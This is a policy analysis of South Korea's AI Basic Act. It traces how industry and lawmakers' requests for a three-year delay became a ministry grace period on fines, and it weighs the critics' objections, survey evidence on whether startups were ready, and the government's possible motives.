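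Lee gives the example of workplace surveillance. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its plant in Dangjin, and critics called them tools for monitoring workers. The robots would probably not count as high-impact, because the draft rules generally excluded surveillance that does not directly endanger life or physical safety. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which also protects fundamental rights.

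The more consequential criticism concerns hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to diagnose patients, screen job applicants or assess loans. Under the ministry's reading, they are mere "users" and do not have to explain their use of AI to the people affected. The developer has duties, but it has never dealt with those people and may not know how its customer uses the system's output.

The ministry's approach has some logic, since the supplier knows most about how a system works, and hospitals and banks already answer to their own regulators. Lee Keun-woo also warns companies that having no operator duties does not free them from all responsibility, and notes that the Act defines rejected applicants as "affected persons". But the civic groups have the better argument about these applicants, because the definition does little for them if the Act does not require the employer who made the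 decision to explain it.

Byoung-il Oh, by then director of the Digital Justice Network, repeated his objection that the Act bans no uses of AI, while the EU bans some, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Only the Assembly could have added such bans. Critics outside activist groups included the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, who titled his article on the September draft *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

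The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, still considered the rules too broad. In October 2026 it asked for 19 changes and complained that AI for purely internal use faces the same regulation as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo. The decree exempts internal use from the notice and label duties but not from the high-impact duties. A bill by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would instead expand the high-impact list to include AI that assigns work or manages staff.

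The ministry is now reconsidering whom the Act should cover. A study group it set up in March 2026 has held 49 meetings, and a working group began turning its ideas into draft clauses in September, according to ZDNet Korea. The ministry planned to present the reforms, mainly changes to the categories of operator and user, at a public hearing in December 2026.

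## How did a request for a three-year postponement become a grace period on fines?

KICA's chairman, Park Sung-ho, also asked for more time at the February 2025 Assembly hearing where he criticised the duties. He wanted the Act's support for industry to start on schedule and its regulatory parts to be phased in after two to three years. He said no country had yet fully implemented such a law, so enforcing the regulation first could burden the whole industry. The Asia Business Daily's headline called this a "grace period", and the usual Korean word for such delays, 유예, can mean either a postponed duty or a suspended fine. Park seems to have meant a postponement, because he contrasted the regulatory parts with the support that should start first.

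At the time, the science ministry cited a March 2024 survey that put Korean AI technology 1.3 years behind that of the United States. The gap existed before the Act passed, but supporters of a delay feared that the Act would make it harder to close.

On 17 April, lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, the largest in the Assembly, proposed delaying Articles 31 to 35 by three years. Hwang argued that regulating too early could make Korea miss its chance to become an AI power, according to *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex. Her bill would have postponed the duties on labelling, very large systems and high-impact AI until January 2029. It did not cover Article 36, so large foreign operators would still have had to appoint a Korean representative in January 2026.

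Six days later, Park told a press conference that he too had been advocating a three-year postponement, but added, "I am not sure if postponement alone is the best solution," according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*. He gave the example of a short AI voice clip that has to carry a ten-second disclaimer. A postponement would only delay that requirement by three years, so Park also wanted exceptions or a narrower scope, and he suggested watching what Europe did. He said that KICA needed to see the draft decree before making a judgment.

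The Korea Startup Forum does not appear to have asked publicly for a delay. Its one known statement on the Act from this period came on 6 January 2026, at a roundtable that Startup Alliance held with Hwang. Choi Ji-yeong, the forum's executive director, said that startups often lack the people and money to respond to new rules. She asked for clear standards and interpretations, and for support to reduce the cost of compliance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. The Act was two weeks from taking effect, so a request for postponement would have had little chance by then. The forum may have asked for one earlier, in private or in a document that is hard to find, but this evidence does not show that it supported a three-year delay.

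### From suspending duties to suspending fines

Hwang's party won the presidency in June 2025, but this did not speed up her bill. She told MLex that the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not yet settled its AI policy (Choonsik Yoo, *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists what is probably her bill, no. 2209896, as under deliberation and records no step after its introduction. The articles her bill would have delayed took effect on time. The Assembly amended the Act in January 2026, but the changes concerned other matters, such as public procurement and support for people who have difficulty using AI.

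Bae Kyung-hoon, the new president's nominee for science minister, took a position between Hwang's bill and the Act as it stood. At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, he called for regulation in phases and said the provisions on fines should be postponed or eased. The government had been internally discussing a delay of up to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon*. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* that Bae supported amending the Act to suspend the fines. An amendment would have given companies more certainty than a ministry policy, because the ministry could not have ended the suspension early on its own.

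The ministry settled the main question on 8 September, when it presented the first draft of the decree. It would not suspend the duties but would allow some kind of grace period on fines. Yoo (2025) wrote in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the ministry dismissed concerns that the law would deter the Korean AI industry.

Hwang then changed her request, asking at a parliamentary audit on 29 October for a grace period of about three years on both investigations and fines for ventures and startups. The duties would still apply on time, and large companies such as Naver would not get the grace period. She also proposed giving companies time to correct a breach before the ministry fined them. The Act already works this way for most duties, since a company faces a fine only if it ignores an order. Her proposal would have made the most difference to companies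 that failed to tell users about AI or to appoint a representative.

Bae replied that startups felt "significant pressure" over investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period for these as well. He was thinking of a grace period of more than one year for fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

On 12 November the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period on fines of at least one year. It was still collecting views on how long the period should last and how it would work. In the meantime, a support centre would answer companies' questions, and the ministry planned to help pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. The announcement did not cover investigations, which the ministry suspended only when the Act took effect.

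The November announcement also contained no exception for serious harm. Taken literally, it would spare a supplier whose poorly managed diagnostic software had injured a patient, as well as a shop that forgot a notice. That would be hard to defend, since the Act regulates high-impact AI because it can do such harm. The ministry was still working out the terms, so it may have dealt with this case later.

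The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. In July 2026, Seungmin Helen Lee of the Stimson Center still treated an extension beyond January 2027 as an open question, and no decision appears to have been announced by mid-November. An extension doesn't seem to have been a priority for lawmakers or startups. None of the nine amendments that iNews24 described in August would delay duties or fines. Startup Alliance listed the Act among twelve issues for the Assembly's 2026 audit, but it called for rules proportional to a company's size and actual risk, according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026).

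### One undisclosed chatbot under three sets of rules

Lee Kwang-wook, the Hwawoo lawyer, explains that an online shop is an operator under the Act if it connects another company's language model to its customer-service chatbot. Suppose such a shop's chatbot answers under a human name, so customers cannot easily tell that it is AI, and the shop never tells them. A customer then complains to the ministry in March 2026.

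| | The Act as written | Hwang's bill of April 2025 | The grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shop have to disclose the AI? | Yes | Not until January 2029 | Yes |
| Has it broken the law? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the ministry investigate? | Yes | There is no breach to investigate | It has the power but has suspended its use |
| Can it expect a fine? | Yes, up to 30 million won, with no order first | No | Not during the grace period |

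In March 2026 the shop pays no fine under either the bill or the grace period, but under the grace period it is breaking the law. A business partner could insist that it comply with the Act, and a customer who sued over bad advice from the chatbot could at least cite the breach.

It is unclear whether the ministry can fine companies for old breaches once the grace period ends. If the shop adds a notice in December 2026, the ministry could in theory still fine it for the preceding months, because the November announcement promised only a period without fines. That seems unlikely, since it would defeat the purpose of giving companies time to adjust. A shop that still has no notice when the period ends would have a much weaker case against a fine.

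### How unprepared were the startups?

The best-known evidence that companies needed more time is a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI startups, published on 3 December 2025. Only 2 percent had drawn up a plan for complying with the Act. Another 48.5 percent did not know the details and had not prepared, and the same share knew about the law but had not done enough. These shares correspond to 2, 49 and 49 companies, which leaves one unaccounted for. The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* groups together everyone outside the 2 percent, although some had done something but not enough and others had done nothing.

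The newspaper's account does not give the survey's dates, the exact question asked or how Startup Alliance found the companies. An article in the same newspaper in January 2026, *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, dated the survey to "last month", but that may be the date of the report.

Startup Alliance had also surveyed 101 startups that develop or provide products or services using AI. The survey ran online from 10 to 19 September 2025 through Remember, a business networking platform. Seventeen of the startups were at the seed stage, and 19 had raised at least 20 billion won. The published questions were about government policy, and none covered compliance with the Act. Asked which AI policy they had the highest hopes for, 22.8 percent chose better infrastructure and 20.8 percent chose regulatory reform.

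The matching number of companies suggests that Startup Alliance ran one survey and published it in two parts, but neither report is known to confirm this. If the startups answered the compliance questions in the September survey, hardly any could have had a plan, because the draft decree was at most eleven days old and the draft guidelines at most two. If they answered in November or December, they had been able to read the drafts for at least six weeks, and the 2 percent figure is more troubling. Either way, people who answer an online survey on a networking platform are not a random sample of Korean AI startups.

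The companies also named the provision they found most restrictive. Certification of reliability and safety was chosen by 27.7 percent, transparency about datasets by 23.8 percent, designation as high-risk AI by 17.8 percent, and labelling by 15.8 percent. This order is surprising because certification comes under Article 30, which Hwang's bill would not have delayed, and the Act does not fine companies for lacking a certificate. The Act also only requires an outline of the data from operators of high-impact AI. So about half of the companies chose provisions that were unlikely to affect most of them much.

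Many of them had probably misunderstood the Act, which fits with nearly half saying they did not know its details. This supports Startup Alliance's complaint about unclear standards more than it supports a long delay. A startup that wrongly believes it needs a certificate would benefit more from a clear explanation than from a three-year postponement.

A simpler argument for more time is that the ministry published the final guidelines the day before the Act took effect, so even a well-informed company had almost no time to adapt. The EU, by contrast, planned from the start to introduce its duties over several years. But these points justify a delay of about a year after the final rules appear, and Hwang wanted three.

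### What a grace period leaves in place

Startup Alliance argued in its December report that postponing investigations or keeping fines small would not remove the risk to companies. Startups had told the ministry in April that an investigation could seriously harm a small firm even if no fine followed. Suspending investigations largely meets that objection while the suspension lasts, but it does not reduce the work of complying.

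In January 2026 an employee at one AI startup told The Asia Business Daily that the Act had brought his other work almost to a halt. He was the company's only policy employee, and he had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read. Many startups had nobody in such a post. Another startup representative said that asking the ministry's support desk for help meant handing over internal documents and technical information, which was harder for a small company. This is a weakness in the ministry's plan, because the desk was supposed to help such companies during the grace period.

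Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance also saw more startups treating their products as high-impact AI from the beginning, in case the rules applied. She presented this as an obstacle to innovation. It may be one for companies whose products carry little risk, but the Act was meant to encourage roughly this kind of caution among companies that make loan-screening software.

Critics object that the ministry has left the duties without consequences. Seungmin Helen Lee argues that a fine of 30 million won would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies even if the ministry imposed it, while the EU's maximum is 35 million euros. She recommends phasing in higher fines on a timetable and opposes a longer grace period. Civic groups had complained that the penalties were weak even before the ministry suspended them.

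Lee exaggerates slightly in writing that the grace period removes all consequences, because a breach can still matter in a contract or a lawsuit. Some companies are also preparing without the threat of a fine. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November 2026 that companies were considering a "medium-risk" category for services outside the high-impact rules that could still harm consumers, according to ZDNet Korea. Such companies probably have legal departments, and critics worry more about other companies.

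Suspending investigations weakens the law more than suspending such small fines does. Without investigations, the ministry has little chance of learning whether a maker of hiring software has written a risk plan. The lack of an end date makes this worse, because a company that expects another extension can reasonably put the work off.

### Why the government may have chosen this compromise

Lee attributes the grace period to companies' requests for time, the proposal to delay the Act until 2029, and the delays to the EU's law. She quotes no official on this, and several other explanations are plausible.

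President Lee Jae-myung's government wanted to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates this effort, launched on 8 September 2025, the day the ministry presented the draft decree to it. The AI action plan of February 2026 lists regulatory reform among its twelve fields, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This goal gave the government a reason to be lenient with companies even if no association had asked. But the same goal would have justified a full postponement, so it does not explain why the ministry refused one.

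Two of the new ministers came from the industry. Bae had led LG AI Research, and Han Seong-sook, the minister for small businesses and startups, was a former chief executive of Naver. A KICA representative said the industry had high expectations because people who had developed large language models were joining the government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon*. Bae had argued for light regulation in 2024, before he became a minister, so he may have needed little persuading. There is no comparable evidence of Han's views, and Han's ministry was not in charge of the Act.

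In October 2025, BSA asked the Assembly to suspend companies' obligations for a time after the Act took effect, according to *Software trade group urges South Korea to delay AI law's regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025). The ministry had already chosen a grace period on fines by then, so this request cannot explain that choice. It might have encouraged the ministry to suspend investigations too, but Bae said the reason was the burden on startups. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that a year later Amazon Web Services, a BSA member, called the Korean Act a reference for other countries. The article describes a first year based more on guidance than punishment.

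The EU's example is also weaker evidence than it first seems. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause in the EU's AI Act in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Officials in Seoul could follow that debate, but the EU did not adopt a delay until 2026, when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software to December 2027. It kept the duty to disclose chatbots, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Korea also kept its disclosure duty, but it did not postpone its high-impact rules. A company that sells hiring software in both places already has duties in Korea, though it won't be fined there yet, and has more than a year before the EU's high-risk rules apply.

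Pressure from the United States may also have influenced the outcome. Yoo noted in September that refusing a postponement could cause trade tensions with Washington. Even if American pressure was strong, it did not get the duties suspended.

The ministry's own delays may explain the grace period as much as the lobbying does. The ministry had planned to release a draft of the decree by the end of June 2025 but released it in September, and companies did not see the final guidelines until 21 January 2026. Fining them from the next day, when the Act took effect, would have been hard to justify regardless of the lobbying. A grace period avoided that problem and did not need a vote in the Assembly, where Hwang's bill had not advanced.
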